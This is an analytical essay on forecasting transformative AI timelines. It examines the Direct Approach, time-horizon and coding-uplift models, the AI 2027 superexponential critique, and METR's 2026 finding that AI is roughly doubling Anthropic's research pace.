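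Yudkowsky reasoned that either existing methods would work sooner than Cotra expected or someone would replace them. So far the evidence favours the first possibility. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but that the new method has not appeared, since scaling laws have mostly held.

### Text that a judge can't tell from a scientist's

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, starts from the scaling law for loss rather than from a comparison with the brain. Its premise is that if nobody can distinguish an AI's work from a human expert's, the AI is as good as the expert at that work. Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the work to compare because it thought AI that could automate science would transform the economy.

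In the Direct Approach, a judge reads a text one token at a time and tries to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The better the model, the more the judge has to read. The scaling law helps because the reducible loss, the part above the floor, is also the average amount of evidence that each token of human text gives an ideal judge. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure has to reach odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. As a rough approximation,

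tokens an ideal judge needs = 2.2 / reducible loss

Under the published formula, Chinchilla had a reducible loss of about 0.25, so an ideal judge would need only nine tokens to tell its text from human writing. People use evidence less efficiently. The central guess in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is that they need 53 times as much text, or about 480 tokens, which is less than a page.

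An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. To write a paper of that length that passes as human, a model would need a reducible loss of about 0.021, a twelfth of Chinchilla's. Halving the reducible loss takes 100 times the compute, so without better algorithms, reaching 0.021 would take roughly ten million times Chinchilla's compute, or about 5 × 10^30 FLOP.

The required compute is extremely sensitive to how long the model must fool the judge. Fooling the judge for ten papers instead of one requires a reducible loss ten times lower, which takes about three million times more compute because the scaling law's slope is so shallow. Forecasters who differ modestly on how long the test should last can therefore end up with very different compute thresholds.

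Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tried this on Epoch AI's model in 2024, when the model's median date was 2033. Raising the required length of text tenfold moved the median to 2057. The median moved to 2076 under the assumption that human judges need only two to five times as much text as an ideal judge. Both inputs came from polls of Epoch AI's staff, and Epoch AI calls the figure for human judges perhaps the most subjective in the model. Convergence Analysis also ran a related version with the corrected Chinchilla constants, which moved that version's median from 2054 to 2044.

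Epoch AI regards the result as a soft upper bound on the compute required, since AI might transform science without imitating scientists' writing. It therefore lowered its estimates by multiplying their distance from 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale by 5/7. The test could also be too easy, because a model might write a convincing paper about an experiment it could not have designed, and a judge who sees only the text would miss this.

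With its default inputs, the version of the Direct Approach on Epoch AI's website gives a median of 2029 and an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, an early description of the method, said it would most likely prove useless for forecasting. But the method does include a reason for its threshold and a formula that shows how the date depends on that threshold, so a reader can replace any input and see how the date changes.

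### How long a task must AI be able to do?

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone called Automated Coder. A leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The group's December 2025 model extended METR's time horizons until they reached the level the group thought Automated Coder required, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls a guess.

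Kokotajlo originally guessed that AI would need an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut this to one year, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". He also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The date formula can separate the two changes. The table uses a starting 80% horizon of one hour, 2,000 working hours a year, and plain exponential growth.

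| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 5.5 months per doubling | Wait at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.6 | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 year | 11.0 | 60 months | 44 months |

Lowering the threshold alone moves the forecast date nine months earlier, and shortening the doubling time alone moves it 19 months earlier. Kokotajlo's actual dates are earlier than those in the table because his model also lets growth speed up. But the table shows that the new doubling time, which was based on measurements, probably mattered more than the new threshold, which was based on almost no measurements.

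The horizon that a programming job requires depends on the job, but a new model can change a forecaster's estimate of it by showing how much work a model with a given horizon can do. If Claude Opus 4.6 did more useful work than Kokotajlo had expected from a model with its horizon, he had grounds to think that a shorter horizon would be enough. To make that case, he would have to say what he had expected at that horizon and what he saw instead.

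Opus 4.6 also affected three inputs to the forecast: it raised the latest horizon, helped to justify the shorter doubling time, and lowered the threshold. Each change may be reasonable, but if the model was unusually good for its date, all three inputs are wrong in the same direction.

Some arguments for a threshold below one year don't depend on any particular model. Alexander points out that many employees may stay at an AI company for less than a year. If so, a series of people who each work there for only a few months can still do valuable work, and perhaps a series of AI agents could too. But an earlier re-analysis of METR's data mentioned 125 years as a possible threshold for automating programming. That is about seven doublings above Kokotajlo's one year, which would take 28 months at his doubling time.

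A required horizon also means little unless the forecaster says what kind of task it refers to. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, models could reach one year on the easily checked tasks about 17 months before they do so on METR's tasks, and on the randomly chosen company tasks four to six months after METR's.

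### The uplift model from start to finish

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred coding uplift to time horizon as a measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that they did not know which time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Coding uplift is how many times faster a company's software engineers get through their coding work with AI than without it.

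Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1x means no gain at all. The formula is then

months remaining = doubling time × log2((uplift at Automated Coder − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x at Automated Coder. The calculation has four steps:

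1. The present gain is 2 − 1 = 1.
2. The required gain is 20 − 1 = 19.
3. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log2(19), or 4.25, doublings.
4. At 5 months each, these take about 21 months, which from mid-August 2026 leads to May 2028.

The current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study of programmers found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4x on average. Kokotajlo chose a value between these results.

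If the true figure is 1.2x, the present gain is only 0.2 and has to grow 95-fold, which takes 6.6 doublings, or 33 months. At 1.04x, it takes more than 44 months. That adds nearly a year, although an engineer would struggle to tell whether AI was saving 4% or 17% of the time. Because the calculation subtracts one from the uplift, small errors in the uplift estimate shift the forecast a lot when uplift is low, and much less once it is well above 2x.

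The doubling time comes largely from two surveys at Anthropic. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x in September 2025 to 4x in April 2026, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the April survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to 5 months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the 21-month wait falls to 15 months.

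The two surveys are not directly comparable, however, because the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. If five engineers reported uplifts of 1.1x, 1.2x, 1.25x, 4x and 10x, their median would be 1.25x but their geometric mean would be 2.3x. The gain would appear to rise about fivefold, from 25% to 130%, even though the answers were the same.

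Employees may also exaggerate. The AI Futures Project argues that this would not affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration had been growing. That is correct if people inflate the gain by the same factor each time, because the factor cancels out. But Kokotajlo's inputs suggest that the exaggeration did grow. A gain of 1 in August 2026 that doubles every 5 months implies an uplift of about 1.2x in September 2025, close to what employees reported, and 1.6x in April 2026, far below the 4x they reported. The unusual strength of Mythos Preview explains some of this difference, but probably not all of it. If the rest is exaggeration, the surveys overstate the growth rate as well as the level.

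### Why 20x?

Automated Coder isn't defined in terms of uplift, so the forecaster has to decide what level of uplift would correspond to it. An uplift of 20x could mean that AI does 95% of the coding work in almost no time and people do the remaining 5%, so the whole job takes a twentieth as long. By the same reasoning, AI would do half the work at 2x.

The 20x figure is uncertain because the right level depends on how badly AI does the work it is worst at, which average speed doesn't measure. If the last 5% of the work includes tasks that AI can't do at all, a company might refuse to lose its programmers even at 20x. If AI can do those tasks, but more slowly than people, the company might prefer the AI at a much lower uplift.

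Lifland and his co-authors took their figure from the full AI Futures Model, which has an uplift of 32x at Automated Coder in its median case. They lowered it to 20x because the model leaves out the option of using AI for tasks that AI does less efficiently than people. Using 32x instead would push the forecast date back by less than four months, and using 10x would bring it forward by about five. They make a good case that this threshold is less of a problem than the required time horizon, for which serious proposals differ by a factor of more than 100.

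### From three ranges to a range of dates

A single date of May 2028 doesn't show most of this uncertainty. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at Kokotajlo's values. The uplift figures come from the evidence above, except for the 10x threshold, which is a round lower value. The slower doubling time of seven months comes from METR's original trend and is included only for comparison.

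| Input | Value that gives an early date | Result | Value that gives a late date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 4x | September 2027 | 1.2x | May 2029 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | November 2027 | 7 months | February 2029 |
| Uplift at Automated Coder | 10x | December 2027 | 32x | September 2028 |

The present value is the least certain input to this forecast, although in most forecasts it is the easiest to establish. Better measurements of how much AI helps programmers today would narrow the forecast more than further argument about the threshold would.

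Automated Coder arrives in about six months, in early 2027, if all three inputs take their early values, and in 51 months, in November 2030, if all three take their late values. These extremes are unlikely because they require all three estimates to be wrong in the same direction. If each range instead has an 80% chance of containing the true value, and the inputs are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 80% range for the date runs from mid-2027 to about September 2029.

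Even that range is probably too narrow. The high value for present uplift and the short doubling time both come from Anthropic's surveys, so both inputs point to an early date if the surveys are right and a late one if they are wrong. The range also assumes steady exponential growth, but the authors expect growth to become somewhat faster as Automated Coder approaches.

Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland's own ranges also account for other methods and considerations, and are wider. Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Halstead's extended to 2050 and Lifland's to 2070. All three forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would not show that they were wrong.

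### Three methods with the same answer

The August forecast combined three ways of setting the threshold: coding uplift, the required time horizon, and the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three "independently" gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

Agreement between methods is good evidence when their errors are unrelated. Two surveyors who measure a field with separate instruments and get the same length are probably both right. But if they share a tape measure, their agreement is not evidence that the tape is accurate.

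The three methods use different data, and METR's tests, employees' opinions and company accounts could easily have shown very different growth rates, so their agreement has some value. But each method only sets the effective compute that Automated Coder requires, and the same model then converts that level into a date. If the model is wrong about the growth of compute or algorithms, all three dates can shift together.

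The same person also chose the threshold for each method. A revenue example shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose an AI company's annual revenue is $60 billion and grows sixfold a year, within the five- to sevenfold range the authors expect.

| Revenue said to mark Automated Coder | Wait |
|---|---|
| $300 billion | 11 months |
| $1 trillion | 19 months |
| $3 trillion | 26 months |

Nobody has evidence that would settle which of these figures is right. Someone who already expects Automated Coder in about a year and a half could find $1 trillion the most natural choice without calculating anything, because a trillion-dollar company fits how they picture the world by then. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the results of the simple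 uplift model before he set his uplift values.

Readers raised the same concern about Cotra's report in the comments on Alexander's review at Astral Codex Ten. One suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom because only one relevant study existed. The reader answered that Cotra later shortened her forecast through about five other changes to the model, so she must have had room to adjust it. The exchange shows why people can't rule out bias in a model with several guessed inputs, though it doesn't show that anyone was biased.

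Comparing the authors is more informative than comparing the methods, because the methods agreed closely when one person supplied the guesses. All three authors had the same methods and data, but Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. That 26-month gap comes from their choice of inputs, the weights they gave each method and their final adjustments.

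The agreement would be stronger evidence if a different person set the threshold for each method, wrote down the reasons, and published the number before anyone calculated a date. It also did little to keep the forecasts stable when new evidence arrived. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

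## Checking claims that AI will speed up its own progress

The date formula assumes a constant doubling time. Many forecasts of very capable AI within a few years instead assume that the doubling time will shrink as AI takes over the research that improves AI. Better AI would do more of this research, which would produce still better AI sooner. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement. They call its extreme form, in which progress keeps accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability, an intelligence explosion.

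AI's help with research makes growth superexponential only if that help grows faster than the research gets harder, so AI can do a great deal of research without having this effect.

### When the feedback makes progress accelerate

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into stages. More capable AI adds to a company's research labour, more labour adds to its total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Whether each doubling of effective compute comes sooner than the last depends on a ratio:

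next doubling time / last doubling time = growth in difficulty / growth in research effort

Suppose each doubling takes 1.8 times as much work as the one before, because researchers have already used the easy ideas. If AI's help doubles the research effort in the meantime, the next doubling takes 1.8/2, or 0.9, times as long, and growth is superexponential. If the effort rises only 1.5-fold, the next doubling takes 1.2 times as long, so progress slows even though AI is doing more research.

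Research effort can grow more slowly than labour because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that labour and experimental compute are about equally important. If compute stays fixed, effort then grows only as the square root of labour, so doubling the effort takes four times the labour.

Tasks that AI can't do also limit the speedup. If a researcher spends half their time coding and half on other work, making the coding instant would only double their output. Kwa tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers work from how much code they produce, and the answer depends on how much their other work slows them down. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

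Cotra's calculation combines these limits to find how much AI would have to speed up researchers in order to double the pace of AI progress:

1. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference in effective compute. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast.
2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Because effort grows as the square root of labour, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold.
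3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months it might need to be about tenfold.

A claim that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress implies that researchers work as if they had ten days for every actual day. Cotra stresses that the tenfold figure is very uncertain, but the gap between a tenfold speedup for researchers and a twofold speedup in progress explains why people who agree that AI helps researchers a lot can disagree about whether it has changed the pace of progress much.

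### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

The best-known superexponential forecast came with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario. One version of its timeline model started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each later doubling took 10% less time, so the second took about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

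time = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

Ten doublings take 29 months, 20 take 40, and 50 take 44.8. The total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon reaches infinity at that point. In general, the time to reach infinity is the first doubling time divided by the percentage by which each doubling time is shorter than the last.

The model's milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Of its two main forecasters, Eli Lifland put the required horizon at 10 years of work and Nikola Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months. The table shows how long it takes to reach each threshold when every doubling is somewhat longer or shorter than the last.

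| Change in each successive doubling time | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 56 months | 109 months | Never |
| No change | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
| 5% shorter | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% shorter | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

The forecasters' two thresholds differ by a factor of 80. If the doubling time stays constant, the higher threshold is reached 28 months after the lower one. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the gap is only eight months. The percentage change matters far more than the choice of threshold. If each doubling takes 5% longer than the one before instead of 5% less time, the 10-year threshold is reached nearly five years later, and nobody could distinguish these two cases using a few noisy measurements.

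### The critique of the AI 2027 model

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal worked out this formula from the model's code, because the published description gave no equation. Titotal pointed out that neither the starting horizon nor the threshold affects the date of the infinite point. A curve that started at a nanosecond would still reach a trillion years before the end of 2029. A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most common date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

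A forecast that barely depends on how capable AI is today is no longer based on the evidence. Titotal accepts that the formula could still be a reasonable approximation over a short period, and the model did switch to another method once the horizon reached a certain level. But the forecasters would then need evidence for this particular curve, since infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential. They gave it about 40% probability and a plain exponential about 40%, and they included no uncertainty in the 10% reduction.

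The forecasters argued that long tasks need few new skills. They suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9^6 is about 0.53, so the claim matches a curve on which each doubling is 10% easier than the last. Titotal doubts the claim, especially for language models, because there are many more tutorials and examples for short tasks than for long ones. The forecasters also argued that an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which a plain exponential never reaches. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but not a reason to expect it to bend in 2025 or by 10% per doubling.

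The forecasters also cited the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its pretraining ended, and Grok 3 only one month after. Titotal showed that this counts against acceleration. Suppose two models are finished 18 months apart, and the horizon doubles three times between them. If the delay falls from seven months to one, the models are released only 12 months apart. Judging by release dates, the horizon seems to double every four months, but it actually doubles every six.

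Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, agreed with parts of it, and promised to change the write-up. He agreed to remove the argument about release delays, and a June 2025 revision of the model included uncertainty about the 10%. He still disagreed with titotal about methodology and philosophy. Titotal thought most of the objections applied to the revised version too.

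The AI Futures Project replaced the whole model in December 2025. The new model also had a parameter for how the difficulty of doubling the time horizon changes as the horizon grows. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast date of the Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050. The revision made the assumption easier to see and vary, but the data still did not determine the parameter's value. By August 2026, the project preferred to extrapolate coding uplift.

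A superexponential forecast can be refuted. Under the 10% rule, the first five doublings take 18 months instead of 22.5, and the sixth should take 2.7 months. A forecaster who publishes the expected doubling times in advance can check fairly quickly whether the actual times are shrinking.

The AI 2027 model accounted for AI speeding up research in a separate step from the 10% reduction, and that step brought the dates much closer. A reader of such a model should check whether it includes both effects, and whether it uses the same evidence for each. For instance, recent faster growth in the horizon can't fully support both a naturally accelerating curve and a large contribution from AI doing research.

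### What METR measured at Anthropic

For a long time, forecasters had to guess how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

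The main public measurement is based on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could include models Anthropic never released because it dated each model by when it became available to most employees.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7 times the old rate, and that including newer internal models raised it to about 1.9 times. The internal models also make it harder to believe that there was just one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace, as a sceptic could argue from the public models alone.

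The figure of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

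The effect on a forecast is easy to calculate. Take a milestone that is 24 months away at the old pace.

| Pace compared with the old trend | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 22 months |
| 1.4 times | 17 months |
| 1.9 times | 13 months |
| 2.9 times | 8 months |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Progress at Anthropic was also fairly slow before late 2025, and a slow baseline makes later progress look faster. For example, if an index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19, it is rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but if the normal rate was 13.5, it is rising only 1.4 times as fast as normal.

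METR's overall conclusion was that the pace had probably about doubled, but this covered only well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed. METR based the conclusion on much more than AECI, including evidence that Anthropic did not allow it to publish.

Even an exact figure of 1.9 would not establish superexponential growth, because the trend could have steepened once and then continued with a shorter but constant doubling time. To show that the feedback is strengthening, METR would need to find that the pace was still increasing within the past year.

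### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace has risen to 1.9 times its old rate, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. If the pace has actually risen to only 1.4 times the old rate and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to only 1.2 times.

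METR could confidently rule out one rival explanation, that training compute had started to grow faster. It thought causes other than AI had probably been important in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also reported that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

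The employees' average estimate, in informal emoji polls on Slack, was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October 2026. Cotra notes that this is close to the tenfold speed-up she calculated, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of the company's staff for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

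In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first accepted METR's findings and then changed position. Tadepalli tests the polls by considering what their results would imply. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, to losing its best AI models. The 98% figure follows if making everyone seven times faster is worth as much as having 49 times as many people. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject these trades.

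OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to have the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff. By the same calculation, this is a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, enough to raise the overall pace of progress by 10% to 12%. The comparison is not quite fair, because it leaves out the help researchers already got from GPT-5.2. But this question is better than asking researchers to estimate how many times faster they work, because they have to decide what they would sacrifice.

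Tadepalli's other objection concerns compute for experiments, which METR did not rule out as a cause. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt, if this compute had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would raise the pace of progress by a factor of 1.24, which would leave most of a 1.9-fold pace unexplained. Anthropic had good reason to expand its compute, because researchers made more productive by AI have more ideas to test. If it bought the extra compute for that reason, AI would still be an indirect cause, but that part of the speedup would also depend on money and chips. A forecaster who attributes that part to AI labour will expect it to continue even if spending slows.

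### Evidence from Google DeepMind and public records

Google DeepMind, another leading developer, reported no comparable change. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was taking over some components of the research while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

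On 29 November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the October report. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements can be true. The article uses the term for AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, and such help can be a major part of the work while the overall pace stays the same, for example because the research has become harder. The pace may also have changed after the October report. But Kavukcuoglu gave no rate of progress, and a faster release schedule does not measure how much better each model is, so his remark does little to overturn the earlier finding.

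Tadepalli sees DeepMind's recent success as evidence against a large AI-driven speed-up. Six months earlier, DeepMind's public models were well behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the gap has since narrowed a great deal. If the best internal models gave their owners a decisive advantage in research, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. This is a fair argument against the idea that one company's lead will keep growing. It is weaker evidence about the overall speed of progress, because DeepMind may have used AI in its research too, as Kavukcuoglu's remark suggests.

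Outsiders can also look at public competitions. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined records for training a small language model (nanoGPT) and a small image classifier (CIFAR-10). Some of the records were set with help from language models, but by August neither series showed a clear change of slope like those in mathematics and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The paper describes this result as puzzling because another team had reported early in 2026 that AI could cheaply improve on the best results for every optimisation problem it tried. What works inside a frontier company may not show up in such small projects. But if AI were already speeding up the search for better algorithms everywhere, these competitions are among the first places we would expect to see it.

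The combined revenue of several companies can grow faster each year even if no single company's growth speeds up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. The same can happen to any index that combines several sources of progress.

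### The forecasts that moved to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts sharply earlier. Their main milestone was a Superhuman AI Researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the report, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. Afterward, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

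They took METR's report to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. This was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and their own models had not predicted it. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had put the chance below 4%. They then estimated the new date in several ways.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
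| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their main model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Three of the dates come from simple extrapolations that leave out further acceleration, so rejecting superexponential growth isn't enough to dismiss the forecast. But all five methods depend on Anthropic's internal data or its employees' reports, so they share most of their evidence. If Anthropic's progress is not typical, or its staff overestimate their speed, most of the dates would shift together.

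The earliest date also depends on accepting the estimate of 1.7. When a measurement is very unlikely under a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that AI has sped up progress this much, and that an assessment like METR's would report such a speed-up 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The forecaster should then raise the 4% to about 27%. If false alarms happen only 2% of the time, the answer is 65%. The evidence justifies a large change in either case, but its size depends on how reliable the assessment is, and outsiders can only partly inspect it. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their own model and reached no strong conclusions.

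Some people thought the change was overdue. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many others were surprised, because the companies had been saying much the same thing. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Davidson considers the report strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of the pace, driven by labour, is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments prevents any large speed-up, but not against the view he always found more plausible, that the shortage begins later, when the AI workforce is much larger. He adds that some algorithms may work only at larger scales, in which case researchers would need ever larger training runs to find or use them.

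Tadepalli goes further and argues that METR's report doesn't address the step from automated AI research to AI that beats experts in every field. Many people who expect slow progress think that step depends on collecting data outside AI research, which a faster research team can't do by itself. The AI Futures Project's forecast for AI that beats experts in every field therefore rests on the structure of its model. The evidence from Anthropic supports the earlier milestone, automated AI research, much better.

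### Judging evidence that readers cannot see

METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. This is credible, because a method that doubles the pace of progress would be valuable to competitors, but the redaction means readers have to rely on the people who saw the evidence.

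METR, which wrote the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), has experience in measuring AI, took no payment from Anthropic, and controlled its own methods and conclusions. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Neither fact shows that the findings are wrong, and METR did not simply repeat Anthropic's views. It concluded that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold in July.

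That review also shows why access matters. Brinsa reports that Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was not yet speeding up research by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would not have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

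METR worked from records and interviews. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own benchmark scores. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. METR could detect weak reasoning and compare records with each other, but it was less able to catch errors in the scores.

**What does the public part support alone?** The answer differs between the report's three main conclusions.

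| Conclusion | What the public can see | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | AECI trends, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI causes most of the speed-up | Staff polls and remarks from interviews | Most of METR's reasons |
| Nothing obvious will stop further acceleration in the next year | The conclusion | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

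The first conclusion is reasonably well supported without the hidden evidence, although the size of the change is very uncertain. The second depends heavily on trust in METR. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) treats the third as an important part of the finding. The third matters most to a superexponential forecast and is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

Independent testers can check the reported speed-up once Anthropic releases a model for which METR saw only a score. If the pace stays at 1.9 times the old one, Anthropic's public models should gain about as much on Epoch AI's index in the first half of 2027 as they used to gain in 11 months. A gain closer to six months' worth at the old pace would suggest that the speed-up was temporary or that the internal scores were misleading. A similar assessment of another company would help show whether Anthropic is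 a special case.

None of this would prove that AI was the cause. To help show that, Anthropic could publish how fast its compute for experiments has grown, and ask its researchers how much of that compute they would give up to keep their AI models. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld forecasts now and the forecasts themselves in a year or two. The hash, a short code computed from the text, would no longer match if anyone had changed the forecasts. Mowshowitz supports the more forceful step of having Congress subpoena the full report.

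In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. This forecast seems sincere and comes from the people with the best information, but a reader can't count it as a second measurement.

In the meantime, a forecaster can give two dates, one that accepts METR's judgment about the cause and one that uses only the public evidence. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, which gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, is a rough version of the second. METR's report was the largest single reason he moved to 2027, so a reader who gives it half as much weight as he does should end up between the two dates.

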